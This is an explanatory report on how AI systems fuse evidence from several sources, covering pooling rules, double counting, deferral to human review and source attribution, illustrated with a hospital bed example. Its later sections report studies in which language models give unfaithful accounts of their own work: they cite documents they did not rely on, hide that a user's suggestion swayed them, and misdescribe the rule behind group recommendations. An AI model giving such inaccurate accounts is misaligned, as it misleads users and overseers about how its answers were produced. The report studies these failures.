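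These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act also exempts systems that serve only military purposes, so Article 14 would not cover a targeting system like Maven even if a European army used it.

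## How evidence is combined, and how combining it distorts confidence

Under Article 14, an overseer should interpret a system's output correctly. To interpret a fused score, they need to know which rule produced it, because different rules turn the same evidence into very different numbers. The table applies five common rules to the hospital example. The last two columns depend on assumptions explained below.

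| Patient | Scan, laboratory, notes | Mean | Median | Maximum | Multiplied odds | Dempster-Shafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.60, 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.80, 0.50, 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| D | 0.40, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| E | 0.20, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

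### Mean, median and maximum

The hospital system used the mean of the scores. The median is the middle score, and using it would give the beds to A and C instead of A and B. The scan model's 0.80 for B would then count no more than a 0.51. This protects patients from one faulty model, but it also discards a real warning that only a scan could give. The maximum is the highest score, and using it would put B first because one high score is enough. Adding a source can never lower the maximum, so a system that uses it tends to give the same patients higher scores when it has more sources.

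In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when the sources describe alternative situations, only one of which applies. For example, "Cambridge" in a question may mean the English city or the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, and a claim has a 0.30 chance of being true of one city and a 0.80 chance of being true of the other, its probability is 0.55. Taking the maximum is correct when the question is whether at least one of two events happens and one event includes the other, as when a weak program solves only problems that a stronger one also solves.

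The hospital's three models use different evidence about the same patient, so it fits neither description. The mean of such forecasts is usually underconfident. If 20% of patients on a ward deteriorate, and a scan and an unrelated blood test each justify a risk of 0.55 for one patient, a physician who knows both results should estimate a risk above 0.55, but the mean is still 0.55. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves more generally that averages of calibrated forecasts fall too close to the base rate. The problem grows as the forecasts disagree more, according to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024). Averaging can still improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes, because the underconfidence from averaging partly cancels their overconfidence.

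### Weights learned from past accuracy

A weighted mean gives more influence to better sources:

fused score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, where the weights add up to 1

B's rank depends on these weights. B stays ahead of C only while the scan model's weight is above 0.24, assuming the laboratory and notes models split the remaining weight equally. When all three models are weighted equally, the scan model's weight is 0.33.

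The simplest way to set the weights is to compare each source with known outcomes. *SLiMFast* (Joglekar, Rekatsinas and colleagues, 2015) defines a source's accuracy as the probability that what it reports is correct, and estimates it from a few labelled cases together with facts about the source, such as a scientific article's age and number of citations. In some of the paper's tests, ten labelled cases were enough to identify the true answer more than 90% of the time.

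When no outcomes are known, truth discovery estimates the answers and the weights together. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the usual procedure. The method starts with provisional weights, works out the best-supported answer to each question, raises the weight of sources that gave those answers, and repeats until little changes. One version chooses the weights w and answers v* that minimise

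sum over all questions and sources of w(source) × distance(source's answer, v*)

with a constraint that stops every weight from falling to zero. In the survey's example, two of three sources give Barack Obama's birthplace as Kenya and one gives Hawaii. A majority vote picks Kenya. Truth discovery picks Hawaii, because the source that gave it has earned a higher weight across the full set of questions.

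Without outcomes, though, the method can rely only on agreement, and sources that copy the same mistake also agree. Some methods therefore discount copied answers. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem at Google, where 12 programs had extracted 1.6 billion statements from over a billion web pages. Some programs used the same underlying techniques, so they could make the same errors. After the researchers improved the fusion methods, statements with a fused probability above 0.9 were correct 94% of the time, but those below 0.1 were still correct 20% of the time.

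Most of these methods also keep each source's weight the same in every case. A scan model that is reliable overall but poor on elderly patients would keep its high weight when the patient is 85.

### Multiplying the odds

The odds of an event are p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 0.20 has odds of 0.25. This rule starts from the base rate and multiplies in the evidence from each source:

fused odds = base-rate odds × (source 1 odds ÷ base-rate odds) × (source 2 odds ÷ base-rate odds) × ...

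Suppose 20% of patients on the ward deteriorate, which gives base-rate odds of 0.25. Each of patient C's three scores is 0.55, equivalent to odds of 1.22, or 4.89 times the base-rate odds. Multiplying 0.25 by 4.89 three times gives odds of 29.2, or a probability of 0.97. Patient D's combined probability is 0.82, even though none of D's three scores is above 0.50, because all three are above the 20% base rate.

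Tammet and colleagues give three conditions for the rule. Each source's probabilities must be calibrated, all the sources must use the same base rate, and their evidence must be independent given the outcome. The last condition means that among patients who deteriorate, and separately among those who don't, knowing the scan score doesn't help predict the laboratory score.

A mistake about the base rate can matter as much as the evidence. If the true rate were 50%, C's fused risk would be 0.65. If the ward's rate were 20% but the developers had trained all three models on equal numbers of deteriorating and stable patients, C's fused risk would be 0.31. The order of the five patients is the same in every case, so a physician could see a sensible ranking and have no sign that the probabilities were wrong.

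In simulations, Tammet and colleagues compared rules for combining evidence using a score equivalent to the long-run growth of a gambler's money. When the sources had independent evidence, averaging achieved 21% less growth than the correct rule. When the sources described alternative situations, multiplying the odds scored worse than answering 50-50 to every question.

Such errors are easy to miss in tests that count only yes-or-no decisions. With two sources and a base rate of 50%, averaging the probabilities and multiplying the odds always give results on the same side of 0.5, but the two methods can lead to different decisions at other thresholds. For example, two reports of 0.20 average to 0.20, while multiplying their odds gives a probability of 0.06. If the threshold for acting is 0.09, the physician would act if given the average but not if given the lower figure.

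### Counting the same evidence more than once

C's 0.97 is badly wrong if all three models' outputs reflect only one laboratory result. For instance, the scan model may take that result as an extra input, and a doctor may have copied it into the notes. The three outputs then count as only one piece of evidence, and C's risk is 0.55. About 55 of 100 patients like C would deteriorate, but the system would lead the physician to expect 97.

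In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) analysed 104 million clinical notes and found that 50.1% of the words duplicated earlier documentation. They did not study the effect on AI systems, but a model given several such notes may process the same finding many times.

Sources often overlap only in part. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, cite a formula for estimates whose errors are normally distributed, equally large and correlated to degree ρ. The number of independent sources that k such sources are worth is

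k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, three sources provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand provide less than two independent ones would. If this holds for C's three scores, the fused risk is roughly 0.73.

Duplicates distort the mean less, since the average of 0.55 and its copies is still 0.55. But if two of the three models rely on the laboratory result, that result gets two-thirds of the weight, though nobody chose that weight.

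Using several similar AI models does not remove the problem. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when agents share one internal representation of the evidence, it is impossible to tell from their outputs whether their consensus is correct.

### Dempster-Shafer combination

In Dempster-Shafer theory, a source doesn't have to divide all its belief between the possible answers. It can leave some uncommitted, to represent ignorance. The rule for combining two sources, as given in *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules*, multiplies each portion of one source's belief by each portion of the other's. Compatible pairs count towards the answer they share. The rule discards contradictory pairs and rescales what is left:

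combined belief in X = (sum of products of pairs that jointly support X) ÷ (1 − K)

where K is the total of the contradictory products.

For the hospital table, each model leaves 0.25 uncommitted and divides the other 0.75 according to its score. Any belief still uncommitted at the end is split equally between the two outcomes. C's risk comes to 0.59. This version uses no base rate, which is one reason its figures differ so much from the multiplied odds. It also treats the sources as independent, so three copies of a score of 0.80 would combine to 0.92.

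The rescaling can produce strange results when sources conflict. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* works through a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, which can also be applied to a diagnosis. One model gives 0.9 to an infection and 0.1 to a blood clot. Another gives 0.9 to internal bleeding and 0.1 to a blood clot. The two models overlap only on the blood clot, which gets a combined value of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The rule discards the other 0.99 and rescales 0.01 to 1, so the system becomes certain of a blood clot, which both models rated unlikely.

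Tammet and colleagues show that discarding conflict is correct in a narrower setting, where two opposing sources can't both have decisive evidence. Developers could also reject the result when the conflict, K, is too high, but *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that no theory sets the limit. With a limit of 0.70, a system would accept a result when K is 0.6999 and reject one when K is 0.7001.

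### A language model that reads several documents

Many systems now use a language model to combine evidence. In the formal description given in *NOVA* (2026), the model receives a question and several retrieved passages, and returns one answer with a stated confidence between 0% and 100%. No explicit formula connects the passages to the confidence, so researchers study how a model weighs its sources by changing the passages and seeing how the answer changes.

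In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models are more likely to accept a claim when they see copies of the same news report. They found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 sampled articles had a near-copy at another outlet. They then showed four models reports of false claims about invented people, so the models had little else to go on. Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical copies from different outlets. For phi4, the rate rose from 21% to 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% after one report, so copies could not raise its rate much.

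Metales and colleagues also tried adding a note that all three reports were reprints of one wire story. The note reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero but did not significantly change that of Llama 3.2 or phi4, so telling a model about overlap does not always help.

Those models are small or fairly old, and newer ones can do much better. Shao and colleagues built 2,976 artificial cases in which two sources made three reports each and every report had a 65% chance of being right. They told the models exactly how dependent the reports were, so each case had a correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of that probability in all but three of their combined answers. Claude Haiku 5.5 over-counted, giving three fully dependent reports the weight of 2.9 independent ones. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the base rate.

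Real documents rarely come with a stated correlation. In a further test, Shao and colleagues described the dependence only in words, without exact figures. Opus matched the exact probability in 319 of 998 cases, and Sol in 435. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because the description did not contain enough information to calculate the answer.

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. This helped Haiku when the reports were fully dependent. But it made Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports were independent, because they followed the instruction perfectly and ignored four of the six reports.

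A document's claims about its own origin can also mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weighted evidence differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing verified the claim. A writer can therefore make a text more influential by falsely attributing it to a more credible source.

### A test on court cases

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested several fusion rules on 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases. Saka works for JudicialMind, a legal AI company, and so has a commercial interest in such systems, although the main results count against fusion.

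The task was to predict from the facts of a case whether the court had found at least one violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. Cases averaged about 20 to 25 paragraphs of facts, and each paragraph served as a source. A "reader" scored how strongly each paragraph pointed to a violation, and a fusion rule then combined the scores. The readers were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and a simple statistical model of word frequencies trained on 9,000 other cases. The two language models also gave one overall probability per case, which showed how they performed without fusion.

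The court had found a violation in 89.8% of the 1,000 cases. The language models scored a sample of 200, half with a violation and half without.

Saka measured discrimination with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with a violation scores higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For calibration, Saka sorted the cases into ten bands by stated probability and averaged the gap between the stated probability and the actual rate of violations in each band. A smaller average gap means better calibration.

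| System | AUROC, Opus 4.8 | AUROC, GPT-5.5 | Calibration error, Opus 4.8 | Calibration error, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's overall probability | 0.830 | 0.851 | 0.158 | 0.205 |
| Language model's paragraph scores, fused | 0.816 | 0.783 | 0.457 | 0.463 |
| Language model's paragraph scores, averaged | – | – | 0.160 | 0.125 |

Fusion did not improve discrimination for either model. GPT-5.5's score fell, but the sample was small enough that the drop could be due to chance. The word-frequency reader scored 0.831 with fusion and 0.837 with a plain average, so neither a stronger reader nor a more elaborate rule clearly changed the ordering of cases.

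The fusion formulas made calibration much worse, raising Opus's error from about 0.16 to 0.46. In the control, averaging the same paragraph scores left Opus's error at 0.160 and reduced GPT-5.5's to 0.125. The increase in error therefore came from how the system combined the scores.

Saka's explanation is a mismatch in the base rate. The odds formula used the training rate of 89.8%, so only a paragraph scored above 0.898 counts as evidence for a violation. A reader would give a score of 0.70 to a paragraph that favours the applicant, but the formula then divides the odds of a violation by almost four. This can push scores away from the majority class, violations, although Saka writes at one point that it drags them towards it. In a test on long cases, the formula gave 96% of them a violation probability of 0.000.

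In one case, a father sought recognition of his paternity, and the domestic courts rejected the claim as too late without considering the child's interests. The European court found a violation. Opus scored the nine paragraphs between 0.56 and 0.97, with a mean of 0.79, but multiplying the odds gave a combined score of 0.12. With a base rate of 50%, the same formula would have given almost exactly 1.

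Saka also tried a damped version, which divides the total evidence by the square root of the number of paragraphs to allow for overlap. It gave 0.69 in this case, closer to the starting point of 0.898, because damping weakened the effect of the nine paragraphs. The mistake about the base rate remained, since the formula still treated the paragraphs together as evidence against a violation.

Dempster-Shafer combination did worst. On all 1,000 cases with the word-frequency reader, its AUROC was 0.541, against 0.834 for the mean and 0.817 for multiplied odds. It reached a firm answer in few cases, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. For each paragraph, 0.25 of the belief was left uncommitted, but the rule multiplies these amounts together, so almost no uncertainty remains after 20 paragraphs. Saka removed the method from the rest of the study.

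### Prediction sets and deciding which cases need a person

The rest of the study was about when a system should decide a case itself. Saka used conformal prediction, which turns a score into a prediction set, a set of answers built to contain the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A set with one answer signals a firm prediction, and a larger set signals uncertainty.

The hospital could build such sets from 99 past patients who deteriorated and 99 who stayed stable:

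1. For each patient who deteriorated, calculate 1 minus the fused score. For each stable patient, take the score itself. A high value means the score fitted the outcome badly.
2. In each group, put the values in order and take the 90th smallest as the limit. Suppose the limits are 0.55 for deterioration and 0.60 for stability.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose value is within its limit.

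With the mean scores, the set for A (0.62) contains only "deteriorates". That outcome is included because 0.38 is within its limit of 0.55, and "stable" is excluded because 0.62 is above its limit of 0.60. The sets for B and C contain both outcomes, and the sets for D and E contain only "stable".

The method works with any score, even a badly calibrated one, as long as new patients resemble past ones. But the 90% is an average over all patients of each kind. A set with both outcomes always contains the true one, which raises the average, so the one-answer sets may be right less than 90% of the time.

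In Saka's test, the system decided cases where the set contained only one answer and sent the rest to a person. With sets built for 90% coverage, fusion reduced the share of all cases that Opus decided wrongly from 7.3% to 4.7%. But it also reduced the share that the system decided from 51% to about 21%, so the error rate among decided cases rose from about 14% to 22%.

Saka then built a stricter rule that recalibrated the damped score and set separate thresholds for predicting a violation and predicting no violation. The rule decided as many cases as possible while keeping a statistical upper limit on the error rate. Saka tested it on all 1,000 cases, randomly splitting them 200 times into 500 for setting the thresholds and 500 for testing.

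| Target | Rule | Cases decided | Decided cases that were right | All cases decided wrongly | Potential errors sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Standard | 29.1% | 85.9% | 3.8% | 72.1% |
| 95% | Stricter | 14.0% | 96.8% | 0.5% | 96.3% |
| 90% | Standard | 52.0% | 85.4% | 7.7% | 51.9% |
| 90% | Stricter | 19.6% | 96.2% | 1.1% | 92.5% |

With a target of 95%, the stricter rule would decide 140 of 1,000 cases and get four or five wrong. Predicting a violation in 140 random cases would be wrong in about 14, so the rule finds easier cases. But it leaves the other 860 to people, and sending people 860 random cases would already catch 86% of the errors.

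The limit on errors was also unreliable for the rarer outcome, so a lawyer could not safely treat the system's "no violation" decisions as certified. Their error rate exceeded the limit in 46% of the splits, because each split had too few such cases to set a dependable threshold.

These results provide little evidence about the value of language models or fusion. The language models scored only 200 cases, so the figures for all 1,000 must come from the word-frequency reader. Saka also considers the plain mean an equally good basis for the rule. The improvement came from recalibrating the score and choosing the thresholds carefully.

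### What a user needs to know about a fused score

A physician who sees 0.97 beside patient C needs to know which rule produced the number, which sources it combines, how much they overlap, and whether they conflict.

Users who know the combining rule and its base rate can tell which way the score is likely to be wrong. A mean tends to be too cautious when the sources are independent, and multiplied odds are too extreme when the sources overlap. A list of sources lets users see whether one is missing. If the scan model failed and the system averaged the other two, B's score would fall from 0.58 to 0.47, and users who saw only the score would not know why.

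Conflict is easy to show, since B's scores run from 0.44 to 0.80 and C's are identical. Overlap is harder to show because it isn't visible in the scores. Developers can trace where each model's inputs come from and use past patients' data to check whether the models tend to make the same errors. Without that information, agreement can mislead people, as it did in the used-car experiment. A physician who knew that C's three scores all came from one blood test would read the 0.97 as 0.55, and might repeat the test before assigning the bed.

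## Explaining how sources produced a combined score

A physician can't find out that C's three scores came from one blood test unless the system recorded the source of each score. Source attribution is an account of how much each source contributed to a combined result. The simplest kind lists the inputs, and more elaborate kinds calculate each source's share of the score.

### Provenance records

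A provenance record shows which source supplied each score or statement, when, and from what inputs. For patient C, it might look like this:

| Model | Score | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | 0.55 | Chest scan, 07:40; lactate result, 06:15 |
| Laboratory | 0.55 | Lactate result, 06:15 |
| Notes | 0.55 | Ward note, 09:10, quoting the lactate result from 06:15 |

A physician who reads all three lines can see that each model received the same lactate result, but the record doesn't show how much weight each model gave it. The physician therefore can't tell whether the scan model's 0.55 is independent evidence, as it would be if that model gave the lactate result no weight.

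A record also covers only the sources connected to the system. For the school in Minab, it could have shown how old the database entry was, but not the analyst's later observation.

### Leaving out one source

Leave-one-out attribution tests whether a source changed the result. The system removes the source, recalculates the result and compares it with the original. The hospital system could do this by dropping one model for every patient and averaging the other two.

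| Model removed | A | B | C | D | E | Beds go to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A and B |
| Scan | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 | A and C |
| Laboratory | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.18 | A and B |
| Notes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.23 | A and B |

Without the scan model, the order becomes A, C, B, D, E, and C gets B's bed. Removing either of the other models doesn't change who gets a bed. B's bed therefore depends on the scan model alone, and a physician with time to check only one thing should look at B's scan. The scan may well be right, since it could show internal bleeding that has not yet affected the blood tests or the notes. In that case, B may need the bed more than anyone.

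Leave-one-out is unreliable when sources overlap. If the hospital used the maximum score instead of the mean, C would score 0.55 no matter which model the hospital removed, so each of the three would seem to contribute nothing. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents. When each agent has an identical copy, removing one agent changes nothing because its copy still does the same work.

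### Shapley values

Another approach is to divide the score among the sources. B's 0.58 is 0.38 above the ward's base rate of 0.20. With equal weights, each model accounts for a third of the gap between its own score and 0.20:

- scan: (0.80 − 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.20
- laboratory: (0.50 − 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.10
- notes: (0.44 − 0.20) ÷ 3 = 0.08

This works because a mean simply adds up its weighted inputs. Under other fusion rules, such as multiplying the odds, the effect of a source depends on which others the system has already counted. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, allows for this. It adds the sources one at a time in every possible order, notes how much the score changes when a given source arrives, and averages those changes. As a formula, the credit for source i is

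φ(i) = sum over all sets S that exclude i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where n is the number of sources, |S| is the number in the set S, and v(S) is the score the system would give using only the sources in S.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value is the only way to divide credit that meets four conditions. The credits must add up to the whole, sources that always contribute equally must get equal credit, and a source that never changes anything must get none. The last condition is that when two scores are added together, each source's credit for the total must equal the sum of its credits for the two scores.

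Those conditions do not determine v(S) when a source is missing. The system could replace the missing score with the base rate of 0.20, which gives the split above, or average the remaining scores, as in the leave-one-out table. With averaging, the scan model's Shapley value for B is 0.29, its average contribution over the six possible orders. In the two orders where it comes first, it raises the score by 0.60, from 0.20 to 0.80. In the two where it comes last, it raises the score by 0.11. When it comes second, it raises the score by 0.15 after the laboratory model and by 0.18 after the notes model.

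| Method for patient B | Scan | Laboratory | Notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, missing scores set to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Shapley, remaining scores averaged | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Leave-one-out, remaining scores averaged | 0.11 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

All three rows are arithmetically correct. The laboratory model's 0.50 is high for this ward, so it raises B's estimated risk compared with an average patient's. But it is lower than the mean of the other two scores, so including it lowers the combined score. A physician who saw "laboratory: −0.04" without knowing the comparison might wrongly conclude that B's blood tests were reassuring.

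Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computing. Three sources form 8 possible sets, but the 20 or so paragraphs in one of Saka's court cases would form more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculation is feasible for only a few documents. It adds that the method assumes the documents are independent, which is unrealistic when a search has collected them all to answer one question.

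### Credit does not show who is right

B's split would be the same if the scan belonged to another patient. Attribution describes how the system used its sources, and a system can rely heavily on a source that is wrong. To judge whether the 0.80 should count for as much as it does, the physician needs other information, such as the scan model's record on similar patients or the image itself.

Shares are harder to interpret when sources overlap. Suppose the notes model's score for B only repeats the laboratory's blood test result. The chart would show the scan contributing twice as much as the blood test, 0.20 against 0.10. But the blood test would also account for the notes model's 0.08, so its real contribution would be 0.18, almost as much as the scan's.

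Shapley values do not show whether a source is redundant. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this with two identical models. Each gets positive credit, although the system could drop either one and lose nothing. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) gives a worked example in which several automated checks examine a text and any one of them can fail it. The checks that fail a text share the credit equally, so one check built up 0.83 of credit without ever catching a problem that the others had missed.

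A high Shapley value combined with a small leave-one-out effect suggests that a source overlaps with others. The system must also test removing inputs that sources share. When it multiplies the odds, C's score is 0.97. Dropping one model reduces it to 0.86, so each model seems to matter only a little. But if all three models depend entirely on the lactate result, dropping that result returns C to the base rate of 0.20. The system can identify that shared input only if it has a provenance record.

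Some attribution methods are designed to make overlapping sources compete for credit. *MaxShapley* (2025) splits an answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A set of sources gets credit for a point based on the best support within it, so the more relevant of two overlapping sources earns more. This works for rewarding publishers whose articles an AI search engine uses, which is one purpose of such methods, but it is less suited to showing readers how well supported an answer is. Ten articles that independently confirm a fact may each get a small share of the credit, although together they are stronger evidence than a single article with a large share.

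A simpler option is to show the separate scores and flag any wide gaps. This would reveal the disagreement about B, which is not obvious from the three positive shares in the chart. But C would still look well supported, even though its evidence is three versions of one blood test.

### Attribution when a language model combines the sources

When a language model writes an answer from several documents, researchers can estimate each one's influence by removing text and seeing what changes, an approach known as context attribution. *ContextCite* (2024) does this in three steps:

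1. Remove random groups of sources, such as sentences, and measure how likely the model is to give its original answer each time.
2. Fit a simple weighted sum that predicts this likelihood from which sources were present, keeping most of the weights at zero.
3. Treat each source's weight as its contribution.

In one example, 32 such runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation leave-one-out requires, for instance by using a smaller model in place of the large one. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to estimate every source's effect at once.

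Duplicate information causes the same problem here as in the hospital. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined long documents in which a fact often appears in more than one place, such as a chart and the text. Hiding one copy can leave the answer unchanged, so the hidden passage looks unimportant. The standard tests of these methods may understate the problem by excluding many of these cases. One benchmark kept only 37% of the questions whose answer had a copy, compared with 68% of those whose answer had none.

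What a model learned in training can duplicate a source's content and change how much credit the source gets. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four attribution methods on models before and after training them on relevant material. A passage that supports an answer should get similar credit either way, but with Llama 3 8B, the passage rankings before and after training had an overlap of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content. If a system showed a physician only the high-scoring passages, it might leave out the treatment guideline that best supports the answer because the model had learned it in training.

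### Citations and written reasons

Most users never see attribution scores, only citations, which the language model usually writes itself. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on that document. A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a document that seems to fit, which the paper calls post-rationalization. In its experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

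In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with smaller models and a stricter comparison. They copied four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

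With the baseline model, the citation moved in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better overall. All four models had 7 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current commercial systems.

Faithfulness matters more when a reader wants to know how much evidence an answer represents than when they only want to verify a statement. If the citation is correct, they can verify the statement by opening the document, however the model chose it. But suppose a physician tells a model that a patient probably has sepsis, and the model agrees. The agreement is close to a second opinion if the model would have said sepsis anyway, but it adds nothing if the model said so because the physician did.

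In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose this difference. They asked factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included, but at most once in the four tries without it. They also told each model to end its answer by naming any information it had relied on.

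Nine of eleven leading models acknowledged the suggestion in only 1–31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 acknowledged it in 55% of those cases, but also in 23% of cases where it had made no difference. GPT-5 mini's rates were 71% and 65%, so a user could learn almost nothing from whether it acknowledged the suggestion. Models tend to disclose influence more in their reasoning than in their final answers. The researchers trained one small model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning. Its reasoning did so with 74% balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but its final answers stayed at 50%.

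Training on the final statement worked much better. Zhou and colleagues used the removal test to label a model's own answers, corrected the statements about what it had relied on, and trained it on the results. Four small open models reached 85–90% after this training, while the best of the leading models reached 66% without it. But training only on users' suggestions made the models worse at reporting the influence of other sources, such as retrieved passages.

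*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility (whether people find it clear and convincing) and its utility (whether it helps them reach their goal). A plausible but unfaithful explanation is dangerous for trust calibration because it gives people confidence in reasoning that did not produce the answer.

### Explaining a group's choice

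Some systems combine people's preferences instead of evidence. Suppose the hospital's three columns of scores came from three senior doctors, Dr Okafor, Dr Lind and Dr Shah, who each rated out of 100 how strongly they felt each patient should get a bed. A's ratings would be 70, 60 and 56, B's would be 80, 50 and 44, and C's would all be 55. Different voting rules would choose different patients.

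| Rule | What it compares | Beds go to |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Total rating | A and B |
| Most pleasure | Highest rating | A and B |
| Least misery | Lowest rating | A and C |
| Approval | Number of ratings of 50 or more | A and C |

Attribution would show how much each doctor's rating added to B's total, but the hospital's decision to use a total matters more. No later test can show which rule was right, so explaining the outcome means stating the rule and the reason for choosing it. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) examines who should choose the rule when a language model makes the recommendation and reasonable rules give different results.

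Language models don't always describe the rule they appear to follow. In *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025) gave four small models the ratings of 1,500 invented groups and asked for ten recommendations and an explanation for each group. With 25 items to choose from, Gemma 3's choices were closest to the most-pleasure rule, but 74% of its explanations gave averaging as the method. Llama 3.1's choices were closest to the additive rule, and 76% of its explanations cited popularity without defining it. A group member who read that an item was "well-liked by the group" could not check whether the model had treated them fairly.

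Even when the procedure is unknown, we can ask whether its result can be justified. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (2025) justifies a tournament win by finding a set of match results that guarantees it and contains nothing unnecessary. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters, 2026) treats a group's choice as a purchase. Each winner costs 1, and each voter has a budget, representing their influence, that they spend only on winners they approve of. The supporters of a losing candidate must not have more than 1 left between them, or they could have bought that candidate too.

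Suppose each doctor approves of the patients they rated 50 or more, and the beds go to A and C. All three doctors approve of both patients, so each doctor could pay a third of each patient's price. Their budgets would then be equal, which suggests that they had equal influence. But Dr Okafor could instead pay the whole price of A and Dr Lind the whole price of C, which suggests that Dr Shah had no influence. Both accounts fit the result. Boehmer and colleagues propose conditions for choosing between such accounts, and prove that one conflicts with three of the others.

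Equal budgets could also justify giving the beds to A and B. Dr Shah, who does not approve of B, would spend everything on A, and the other two doctors would pay for B and the rest of A. So whichever of B and C lost, its supporters could receive an equally sound explanation of why.

Experiments on explaining group decisions have mostly measured whether people accept them. The survey *Explainability in Mechanism Design* (2022) reports studies in which explanations made participants more satisfied or convinced them that an allocation was fair. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), Fulay, Ravi and colleagues showed some of their 181 participants an interactive display of other people's views and experiences. Those participants considered the decisions more legitimate, even though the decisions went against their stated preferences. Such acceptance is valuable in a democracy, but a moving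 display might also lead people to accept a decision based on miscounted votes.

### Whether people open the sources

Citations can help people calibrate their reliance only if someone checks them. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above some search results. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. The researchers recreated the search pages in April and collected at most three sources for each summary, so they may have missed some clicks.

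In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Even with that instruction, the students rarely looked at the references. They looked at ChatGPT's the most, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems.

Checking a source is often not worth the effort, so low click rates do not prove overreliance. Someone who looks up an actor's age loses little if the answer is wrong. It would be more useful to know whether people check more often when an answer is likely to be wrong or a mistake would have serious consequences, but neither study measured this.

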